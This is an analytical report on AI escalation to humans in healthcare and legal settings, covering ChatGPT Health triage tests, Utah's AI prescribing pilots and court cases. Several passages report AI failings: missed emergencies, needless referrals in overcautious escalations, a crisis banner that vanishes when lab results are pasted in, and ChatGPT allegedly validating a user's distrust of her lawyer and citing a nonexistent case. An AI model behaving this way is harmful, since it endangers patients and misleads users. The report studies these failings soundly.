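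A stronger reason to worry about repeated errors is that they can be harder to detect. Doctors who treat the combination incorrectly can be exposed by the contrast with the majority who treat it correctly, but there is less to compare with when a model gives every patient the same wrong answer. The model's developer can correct every copy at once, which no medical school can do for its graduates, but the correction helps much less if the harm is permanent and takes months to appear.

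Using models from several companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also strongly correlated across 568 questions, at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of those models may have seen some of the answers in training.

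Models may fail the same question because it is hard, just as students can fail the same exam question without copying from each other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice data, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. However, the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation vanished, and it returned as they added models from other companies.

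For escalation, whether a doctor would make the same mistake as the AI matters more than whether another model would, and comparisons between models cannot show this. If doctors fail on the same cases as the AI, sending them those cases mostly adds delay. If they fail on different cases, a doctor is a better check than a second model that fails on the same cases as the first. Shaikh's formula does not require a human reviewer, so the case for using one depends partly on whether doctors and AI make different mistakes.

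The human also has to be able to act in time. In the table, consulting the better doctor when an error costs 1,000 saves 10 in expected harm for a cost of 5. If she reached only 40 per cent of patients before the harm occurred, the saving would be 4, which is less than the cost of the review. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service which shows that timing can matter even when little is at stake. Human workers could generally make up for the AI's technical limits, although it took extra time, but they were much less effective once the customer had become upset. Workers who stepped in before the software called for them could resolve the problem and partly restore the customer's mood. Injury to a patient is far more serious, but in either setting a system that escalates only when the trouble is obvious could bring in the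 human too late.

### Must an optimising system act too soon?

Li (2026), of Massachusetts General Hospital, uses the economics of option value in *Metis AI* to argue that humans should lead wherever the consequences are permanent. In Li's account, software that maximises expected value treats a decision as a single calculation and undervalues the ability to change course, so it commits "too early, too aggressively". Li attributes this to optimisation itself and concludes that a larger model would not solve it.

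The treatment example shows why this does not follow. A system that can only choose between treating and not treating will treat, since that is worth 1.2. If it can also test first and then decide, it will choose the test, which is worth 5, while still maximising the average result. It only has to include its own later choices in the calculation, without giving irreversibility any special weight. Dynamic programming, a standard technique, does this by working backwards from the last decision to the first. Pindyck calculated the value of waiting to build the widget factory both by pricing it as a financial option and by comparing strategies in this way, and got $386 each time. Arrow and Fisher identified the error of leaving out the later choice, which a person can make as easily as a machine.

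Shaikh's system explicitly models its later choices by comparing, at each step, handing over the task with working a little longer. Its estimate for working longer includes what the next step might reveal. Handing over is final in this model, so option value gives the system a reason to keep the case until it has learned more. Option value favours whichever step leaves more choices open, which isn't always the step that brings in a human.

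Li's criticism may still fit particular systems. A language model may not have learned to compare waiting with acting, and some act readily. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment, GPT-5-mini tended to act on predictions that were only slightly more likely than not to be right. But four of the eight models tended to escalate even when their predictions were about 90 per cent accurate. Neither model size nor developer explained the difference. These results suggest that deploying one of these models untested is risky, but they are hard to reconcile with a built-in tendency to commit too early.

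Li also argues that optimisation is the wrong approach when the harm from an error has no limit. But if any chance of permanent harm counted as infinitely bad, no doctor could treat anyone either, since doctors sometimes kill patients by mistake. Sending every patient home would be no safer, because some would die of their illnesses.

### When waiting does the permanent harm

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. An infection, for example, can destroy a kidney while the patient waits for a specialist. Suppose that delay in the treatment example would permanently reduce the benefit of a successful treatment from 10 to 3. Waiting for the test would then be worth 0.8 (0.6 × 3 minus 1), while treating at once would be worth 1.2. Treating at once would be better, even though the treatment is as irreversible as before.

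Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) analyses the same conflict in environmental policy, where spending on pollution control and damage from pollution can both be irreversible. In his example, a government can spend $2 billion to stop the pollution now, or wait ten years to learn how harmful it is. If the accumulated pollution disappears at 2 per cent a year, waiting is better by $87 million. If it disappears at 1 per cent a year, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better by $162 million. So when either choice can do permanent harm, one has to compare the permanent harm from acting with that from waiting.

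Waiting may have no option value for a patient with no doctor and no access to a test, because she may have no later decision to wait for. Pindyck's firm would build the factory if its only choices were now or never, because $300 is better than nothing. Likewise, a patient whose only choices are AI-directed treatment today or no treatment at all should take the treatment, which is worth 1.2. Irreversible harm still matters to people with no professional to turn to, however, because the margin is small. If the treatment had a 50 per cent chance of helping instead of 60, it would be worth minus 1, and she would be better off without it.

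Holding back an AI system can also delay learning about it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept that when people can learn the consequences of an irreversible step only by taking it, the case for taking part of that step is stronger. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. But they think such cases are less common than they seem, since biologists can study a forest's plants without felling the forest. Similarly, a hospital can learn much of what it needs to know about an AI system by running it alongside its doctors, comparing the decisions and letting only the doctors' take effect. It may need live use to learn how patients behave when no doctor is involved, which is an argument for a small, staged pilot in which few people are exposed to a mistake before anyone notices it.

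### A bank's protocol for keeping people

*When Not to Automate* (July 2026), by Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica of the AI research lab at the bank Santander, tries to turn concerns like these into a procedure. Each job goes through five checks, or gates, before the organisation decides to automate it. The first requires a minimum net benefit, and the other four score risks from 0 to 1. A job that fails any gate goes no further, and one that passes all five gets a final check on its combined risk.

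| Gate | To pass | If the job fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of automating | At least 15% | Keep the human |
| Loss of unwritten expertise | Below 0.70 | Keep the human |
| Loss of resilience when systems fail | Below 0.70 | Keep the human |
| Exposure to rules requiring human oversight | Below 0.70 | AI acts, human supervises |
| Loss of trust and legitimacy | Below 0.70 | AI assists, human decides |
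| Weighted average of the four risks | Below 0.60 | AI acts, human supervises |

One worked example is the job of senior architects who approve major design decisions in a back office. Four-fifths of their cases are exceptions, the documentation is out of date, and the work requires ten years' experience that only a few people have. Automating the job easily passes the net benefit test, with a 50 per cent gain. But the job scores 0.80 for unwritten expertise, so under the protocol humans keep it. Invoice entry, by contrast, scores 0.00 for unwritten expertise and low on the other gates, so it is automated.

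The expertise score gives 40 per cent of its weight to how hard the knowledge is to write down, 30 per cent to how hard it would be to rebuild, and 30 per cent to how much depends on the job. It considers option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open, from the organisation's point of view. A bank that dismisses its only experienced architects cannot easily reverse the decision, regardless of how it affects any one customer.

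The protocol is much less sensitive to irreversible harm in an individual case. Changing the impact of an error from "low" to "critical" adds only about 0.16 to the expertise score, and no other score uses that input. None of the four risk scores includes a comparison of human and AI error rates, which is central to the escalation rule. One input also seems to change the resilience risk score in the wrong direction. The score is lower for jobs whose holders already detect new kinds of threat, although automating those jobs would remove the people who spot unfamiliar cases.

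Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They set the weights and thresholds by consensus inside the lab, for financial services, and the figures are not official Santander policy. The worked examples are stylised jobs. A comparison with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet, so nobody knows whether jobs that score above 0.70 turn out worse when organisations automate them. Several inputs are judgements on a five-point scale, and the lab has not measured how often two analysts would give the same job the same score.

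## Can AI pass risky clinical decisions to a human in time?

Escalation protects a patient only if the AI system detects the danger and a person can act before the harm is done. A consumer chatbot usually has no doctor to pass the case to, so it can only tell the patient to go to hospital, and she then has to believe it and go.

### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions. That month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested how well it judged urgency. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with test results and vital signs and one without. Three doctors independently rated each case on a four-step scale, from monitoring at home to going straight to the emergency department, and then agreed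 on an answer. The researchers gave the chatbot each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether someone had played down the symptoms.

Half of the scenarios had a single right answer, and two of those were emergencies: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health rated these two as less urgent than they were in 33 of 64 replies, or 52 per cent, and the asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. Digital Health's headline, *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, is based on these two cases. The researchers also sent 128 messages about four unmistakable emergencies (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the chatbot missed none. Across all six emergencies, it underrated the urgency in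 17 per cent of replies.

TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* quotes Isaac Kohane of Harvard, who concluded that chatbots are least safe at "the clinical extremes". His conclusion fits the results for minor complaints better than those for emergencies, since ChatGPT Health always caught the most obvious emergencies.

The asthma case is still alarming. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, low oxygen, raised carbon dioxide and a poor breathing test result meant the patient's lungs were close to failing. In one reply, the model described the attack as "unstable" and needing prompt treatment, but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly because the patient could speak in full sentences. The model detected the danger but overestimated how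 much time was left. It made this error almost every time, so it would probably give the same bad advice to most people having such an attack.

The test differed from ordinary use. The prompt required the chatbot to choose a level of urgency even if it would normally ask questions first, and the researchers' log lists the underlying model as GPT-5-mini, a small model. Stronger models that can ask about the patient's breathing may do better. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot made for doctors tended to overestimate urgency, so not all medical chatbots have the same fault.

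Making ChatGPT Health more cautious would not fix it, because it was already too cautious about minor complaints. When patients should have stayed at home, as with a mild sore throat, it sent them to a doctor in 65 per cent of replies, and in 95 per cent when the message contained no test results. In borderline cases, the urgency it recommended also shifted in 13 per cent of replies when someone had played down the symptoms, compared with 3 per cent otherwise.

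### Suicidal crisis

ChatGPT Health can also show a crisis banner that directs the user to a helpline. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 replies. In scenarios with active suicidal thoughts, it appeared less often when the person had identified a method (17 per cent) than when they had not (24 per cent), although identifying a method is a sign of greater danger. In one scenario, the banner appeared all 16 times when the message described only how the person felt, and never when the message also included laboratory results and vital signs.

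The written replies were safer than the banner. In two psychiatric scenarios with a single right answer, only one of the chatbot's 64 replies gave advice that was not urgent enough. But someone in crisis may not read a long answer. The banner offers them immediate contact with a human, yet it is unreliable because it disappears when a user pastes in a blood test.

Families suing over the deaths of teenagers have made a related claim about companion chatbots, which play the role of a friend or romantic partner and have no clinician behind them. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the app Character.AI, in 2024, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot drew him into an intense, sexualised relationship, and that when he wrote about suicide the app did not direct him to help or alert an adult. In January 2026 the companies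 agreed to settle her case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. No court has decided whether her allegations are true, whether the chatbot contributed to his death, or whether an alert would have prevented it.

Alerting a human is difficult because most alerts would be false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations involves a real crisis, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 people in crisis and 999 who were not, so a crisis worker would reach about one person in danger for every 12 flagged conversations she opened. The extra work may well be worthwhile when someone could otherwise die. But a company that promises human help has to employ enough people to answer quickly, and has to tell users that a stranger may read what they write.

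### What Doctronic's system may renew

The rules for Utah's prescribing pilots exclude emergencies and patients whose condition is unstable, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office is generally less willing to run a test when a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. Unlike ChatGPT Health, Doctronic's renewal service, the first of the pilots, also has doctors who can take over a case.

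Doctronic's system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change the dose. The patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system then checks Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose. A renewal cost $4 at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

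The Utah Department of Commerce's agreement lists about 190 drugs. They include common treatments for high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and drugs for dementia. The list excludes injections and controlled substances (drugs the law restricts because people misuse them), but it includes blood thinners such as apixaban and rivaroxaban. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding.

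An AI system would miss the ulcer if the patient did not mention it, because Surescripts records which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, not what has happened to the patient since. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists other facts that Surescripts would miss but a full medical record might show, such as new kidney disease, a pregnancy, a diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, or a hospital visit at which a doctor stopped the drug. It recommends that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or have a free video visit.

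The officials' main defence was that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. The comparison is fair, though the officials conceded that a full record matters most in long-term illness. They also argued that the list leaves out drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal in the same memorandum that patients on blood thinners have current laboratory results on file and that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

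The memorandum's other proposals for blood thinners are more convincing. Before each refill, the system would ask about signs of bleeding, recent painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first refill would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90 and every six months after that. These checks still depend on honest answers, but they don't require the model to detect that a case is dangerous. The state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

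### The first five months of results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first phase, in which a doctor reviewed every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28 per cent, and doctors judged 31 per cent of these escalations overly cautious. Multiplying the figures gives shares of all requests:

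| What the AI did | What the doctor thought | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 65.5% |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6.5% |
| Escalated | Agreed | 19.3% |
| Escalated | Overly cautious | 8.7% |

The 6.5 per cent matters most for safety, because without a doctor's review those prescriptions would have gone straight to the pharmacy. But it isn't an error rate, since a doctor may want a recent laboratory result before renewing a drug even if the renewal would have hurt no one. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second doctor reviewed these cases and usually thought the extra information unnecessary. At least one of the two doctors approved 97 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended. The rest, which neither doctor approved, made up about 2 per cent of all requests.

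Other early signs were good. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and Doctronic itself rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that the reviewing doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

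But the sample was small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, two doctors could both approve the blood thinner based on the same incomplete history, and this would count as agreement.

The American College of Physicians (2026) similarly argued in a letter to the medical board that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe without supervision. It wants independent, peer-reviewed studies that also look for important problems the AI missed. The college represents doctors, whose work is at stake, but its objection would hold whoever made it. A study could address the objection by having a doctor interview a random sample of patients without seeing the AI's notes, then comparing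 the doctor's history of each patient with the AI's.

### The dispute over supervision

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. Its April letter called for immediate suspension and warned that patients who keep refilling a drug without assessment may stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, stressing that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that patients and pharmacists could always ask for a human. It also invited the board to review the data and comment on future proposals. Smith later told ABC News, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), that he and his colleagues had in effect been told they had no say. None of the five specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

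The board has gained some influence since then. It has a joint working group with the AI office, and it chose the physician who oversaw the reviews in a later pilot. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also argued in a letter to the state that renewals depend too much on individual judgement to count as low-risk paperwork. Doctronic's own system escalated 28 per cent of renewals, which suggests that this is true of many of them.

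Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, raised concerns about the loss of check-ups in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. She also finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if a prescribing error injures a patient, TechTarget reports. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether a company like this is liable for mistakes as a doctor would be.

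Her other worry is scope creep, in which a company substantially changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it faced at the start. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they already hope to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe, and that they can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it overcautious. Such tuning could help the 8.7 per cent of patients whose cases the AI escalated needlessly. But it could also lead the AI to approve renewals automatically for some of the 19.3 per cent whom it rightly sent to a doctor, so any retuned version needs testing again. The state said in its data sheet, reported by TechTarget, that it was in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

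In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) wants common standards that any such AI system must meet before it practises, as doctors must. Utah's advisory group now includes Mello, one of the state's critics.

### How many errors would the reviews miss?

Doctronic's system was still in its first phase in August 2026. To leave that phase, it originally had to complete 250 reviewed cases in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, plus its own approval. This is an improvement, because prescribing allergy tablets without errors is no evidence that the system can prescribe blood thinners safely.

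Even so, 250 cases cannot rule out rare errors. If doctors find no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 78 per cent chance of seeing no serious error in the first 250 cases. Another 1,000 cases without a serious error in the second phase would lower the plausible maximum to about 0.24 per cent, but by then the drugs will already have gone out. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check on only 10 per cent of cases, whereas the agreement requires doctors to review them all. A 10 per cent check would cover only about 100 cases, as few as in the Boston clinic study.

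In the final phase, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. If the system handles 100,000 renewals and makes one serious error in every 1,000, it makes 100 serious errors. A 10 per cent check would miss about 90 of them and a 5 per cent check about 95, even if doctors noticed every error in the cases they reviewed, which is doubtful. A smaller service that issued 1,000 renewals a month would make about one serious error a month, and a 10 per cent check would take ten months on average to find the first.

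If reviewers found ten errors in 10,000 cases, the state would have a usable estimate of the error rate, and the company could fix the cause. Spot-checks can therefore protect later patients, but they do little for a patient whose prescription was wrongly renewed. She may have taken the drug for weeks before anyone opens her file.

The pharmacist may be the last person able to stop a bad renewal before the patient takes the drug. Doctronic has to label AI renewals for pharmacists, who can refer any of these renewals to a Doctronic doctor. But a pharmacist who has only the prescription and the pharmacy's records may not know about the ulcer either.

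The state could catch more errors with the same effort by choosing which renewals to check. Suppose blood thinners make up 5 per cent of the 100,000 renewals and half of the 100 serious errors. Reviewing every blood thinner renewal and 5 per cent of the rest would take 9,750 reviews and cover about 52 errors. A 10 per cent spot-check would take 10,000 reviews and cover about ten. If doctors did the reviews before the drugs went out, they could also prevent the harm.

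### Psychiatric renewals and first prescriptions

Utah's second prescribing pilot, with the company Legion Health, renews only psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy bars it from renewing antipsychotics, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and all controlled substances. Some conditions, which the office calls hard stops, force an immediate handover to a human clinician: suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy, severe side effects, or a patient's request for a person.

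Legion also has strict targets. Doctors must agree with more than 98 per cent of its first 250 decisions, which allows four disagreements, and with more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement has no numerical target. Its 91 per cent agreement rate on renewals would fall well short of Legion's targets if the two companies counted agreement the same way.

However, a system can have a high agreement rate and still fail at the hard stop that matters most. If one in 50 requests came from a patient with suicidal thoughts, the first 250 would include only five. A system that missed one suicidal patient in five would still have about a one-in-three chance of catching all five, and if it missed one, its agreement rate could stay above 98 per cent. The ChatGPT Health experiment suggests that a better test would be to run hundreds of simulated suicidal patients through the system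 before launch, varying irrelevant details to see whether any of them switches off the safeguard.

On 5 October 2026 Utah went beyond prescription renewals and allowed an AI app to issue new prescriptions. Nolla Health's app scans a patient's face, scores the acne from clear to severe, takes a medical history and can prescribe one of eight creams and gels. HealthDay reports that the app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist. In the same period, August AI won approval to refill drugs for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness won approval for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have joined the state's experiment.

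A first prescription involves more judgement than a renewal, because no doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. Nolla's system has to decide whether the spots are acne. But the likely harms of an acne cream are redness, dryness and peeling, which usually clear up when the patient stops using it. Under the state's rule about harm that is hard to undo, a first prescription for an acne cream is therefore a safer test than renewing a blood thinner.

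| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Prescribe eight acne creams and gels |
| Reviewed before issue | First 250 in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Reviewed afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
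| Required agreement | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |

Nolla's rules are the best designed of the three. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires two doctors to review each early prescription independently. It counts missed hard stops separately from general agreement, so a high agreement rate cannot offset even one prescription to someone the rules exclude. The system must turn away or escalate minors, people with severe acne and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. If a severe side effect or critical failure occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review every prescription. The pregnancy rule still relies on patients knowing they are pregnant and telling the app, and doctors usually avoid one of the permitted drugs, tretinoin, in pregnancy.

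The programme is likely to grow. The state has asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 more proposals. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and the rules let the state grant 12-month extensions.

### The harm from running out

All of these safeguards take doctors' time, which Utah is short of. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22 per cent of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and notes that a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The shortage is worse in mental health care, where up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access. During the wait, a patient who runs out of antidepressants may relapse, and one who runs out of blood thinners may have a stroke. Escalating these patients' cases does not help them if no doctor is free.

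Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. That would be up to 37,500 deaths, but the 30 per cent includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and faster renewals do little to help them. The state's memorandum describes the 125,000 deaths only as associated with missed medication. People who miss doses often differ from those who don't in other ways that affect their health.

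The benefit depends mostly on who uses the service. Suppose that in every 1,000 renewals, the AI causes one serious harm that a doctor would have prevented. If one in ten users would otherwise have run out of medication, and one in 100 of those would have been seriously harmed, the service also prevents one serious harm per 1,000 renewals. If half of the users would have run out, it prevents five. If nearly all of them could have had the same renewal from their own doctor the next day, the service does more harm than good.

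Nobody yet knows which of these describes Doctronic's patients. State officials acknowledge they cannot tell how its users differ from other patients, and they have postponed measuring most of the benefits until later phases. Pavelle reports that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. This shows that they like the service, but they might have renewed those drugs without it. Doctronic could learn more by asking patients how many days of tablets they have left and what they would do if the service did not exist.

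Patients also have options besides getting an AI renewal or going without. In Utah, a pharmacist can already supply an emergency refill of most drugs a patient is taking, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without a doctor's approval. That works best for patients who can see a doctor within the month. A short AI renewal with a booked appointment, which the state has proposed for blood thinners, could do the same for those who have to wait longer. They would keep taking their medicine, and a doctor would still see them before a mistaken renewal had run for long.

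## Which legal steps cannot be taken back?

People can correct most mistakes in a legal case while it is open. A claimant who asked for the wrong amount can usually amend her claim, and one who sued too early can often withdraw the claim and start again. But a few steps end the case or make a person lose something that no court can return. If someone takes one of these steps on bad advice from an AI system, getting good advice a week later may not help.

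| Step | What may still undo it | What money would not restore |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the deadline to sue | Extra time, for example if the defendant hid the wrongdoing | A court's finding about who was at fault |
| Pleading guilty | Permission to withdraw the plea, or an appeal, both harder after sentencing | Years spent in prison |
| Giving up or missing an appeal | A short extension in some cases | The chance to overturn a wrong judgment |
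| Signing a settlement | Proof of fraud, improper pressure or a serious mistake | A job or home given up as part of the deal |
| Revealing confidential material | An order to return it, if the disclosure was accidental | The other side's ignorance of it |
| Removal from the country | An appeal or a reopened case, pursued from abroad | Time with family, or safety from persecution |

The standard remedy for a lawyer's mistake is to sue the lawyer for negligence, but such a suit can only recover money and can be hard to win. Suppose a lawyer missed the deadline for a $100,000 claim that had a 40 per cent chance of success. An American court would generally require the client to show that she would probably have won, so she would get nothing. An English court would value the lost chance, perhaps at 40 per cent of the claim. In many American states, a convicted defendant cannot sue his lawyer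 at all until a court has overturned the conviction. Someone who relied on a chatbot has no lawyer to sue and no malpractice insurer to pay compensation, and courts have not settled whether the developer would owe anything.

The hard part of handling deadlines with software is identifying which one applies. Someone injured in New York usually has three years to sue. If she tripped on a pavement that the city should have repaired, she generally has to notify the city within 90 days. A chatbot that can state both rules can still give her the wrong one if she doesn't mention who owns the pavement.

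A person can lose the right to appeal by missing a deadline, even when someone else gave them the wrong date. In Bowles v. Russell (2007), a federal judge had told a prisoner that he had 17 days to appeal, although the law allowed only 14. The prisoner filed within the 17 days but after the 14, and the US Supreme Court held that his appeal could not be heard. Courts are unlikely to be more lenient when the wrong date comes from a chatbot.

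Having had a lawyer, even a bad one, can make a guilty plea easier to take back. An American defendant can sometimes undo his plea by showing that his lawyer's advice was incompetent and that he would otherwise have gone to trial. If he gave up his right to a lawyer and relied on a chatbot, he can't make that argument, because people who represent themselves can't challenge their convictions by claiming that their own defence was incompetent.

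Removal from a country is the most disputed item in the table. The US Supreme Court held in Nken v. Holder (2009) that removal is not automatically irreparable, because someone who wins an appeal from abroad can come back. The government later admitted to the Court that it had overstated how much it helped such people return. Winning an appeal also does not help a refugee whose own government jails or kills her after she is sent home.

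### Asking a chatbot about a criminal case

In 2025 Bradley Heppner, a finance executive, knew he was the target of a criminal fraud investigation. He had lawyers, but on his own initiative he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. Some of what he typed in came from his lawyers. When FBI agents searched his home, they took about 31 of these documents. His lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential. Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, rejected the claim in *United States v. Heppner*.

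Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone defeated Heppner's claim of attorney-client privilege. The conversations were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to keep them, train its models on them and disclose them to the authorities. Sending the reports to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Heppner also gave up any protection for what his lawyers had told him when he shared it with Claude. Rakoff also refused to treat the reports as protected preparation for trial, because Heppner's lawyers had neither written nor requested them.

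The prosecutors had agreed not to read the documents until the judge ruled. Once they read the documents, even a successful appeal cannot make them forget how Heppner planned to defend himself. Better software would not have helped, because the prosecutors would have been entitled to read even excellent reports.

This was one trial judge's decision about a consumer chatbot, and other courts need not follow it. Rakoff left open whether privilege might cover a client whose lawyer had told him to use Claude. The law is also less clear for people who have to prepare their own cases without a lawyer. Until courts settle these questions, anyone facing a prosecution or a lawsuit would be wise to keep confessions and private strategy out of a consumer chatbot.

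### Trying to reopen a settlement

Graciela Dela Torre sued an American subsidiary of the insurer Nippon Life after it stopped her disability payments. In January 2024 she settled. She accepted a payment, gave up all claims connected with the policy and agreed to the dismissal of her lawsuit "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and he told her this was impossible.

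According to the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI, she then uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to draft a motion to reopen the case. The motion argued, among other things, that the lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The judge refused, finding that "second thoughts" were no reason to reopen the case. Nippon Life alleges that she then filed dozens more motions with ChatGPT's help, in that case and a new one, and that one filing cited a nonexistent court decision.

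These are one side's allegations. Kalish (2026) reports in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT lacks the knowledge and intent that some of the claims require. The case was still pending in October 2026.

Even on the insurer's account, Dela Torre had taken the irreversible step a year before ChatGPT played any part, when she signed the settlement with lawyers advising her. Her lawyer later gave her a correct but unwelcome answer, and the chatbot encouraged her to disbelieve it. The dispute that followed took her a lot of effort and cost the insurer a lot in legal fees, but she had already given up the claim. A chatbot could do more damage by agreeing with someone before she signs. A tired claimant who asks whether it would be reasonable to accept an offer and move on may get the reassurance she wants,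 and once she signs, she cannot withdraw when she learns that the offer was too low.

### Are invented citations a serious problem?

The best-known failures of legal AI are invented court decisions. They became notorious in 2023, when the judge in Mata v. Avianca penalised two New York lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). By 23 November 2026, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, had collected 2,334 decisions from around the world that deal with AI-invented material, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

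In the United States, most of these people had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed Charlotin's 1,492 American entries in October and found that 885 of them, or 59 per cent, came from people representing themselves. The share seems to be higher elsewhere. Law360 Canada reports 78 per cent for 111 Canadian decisions involving fictitious cases. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* reports 81 per cent for an Australian collection that also covers other kinds of AI misuse.

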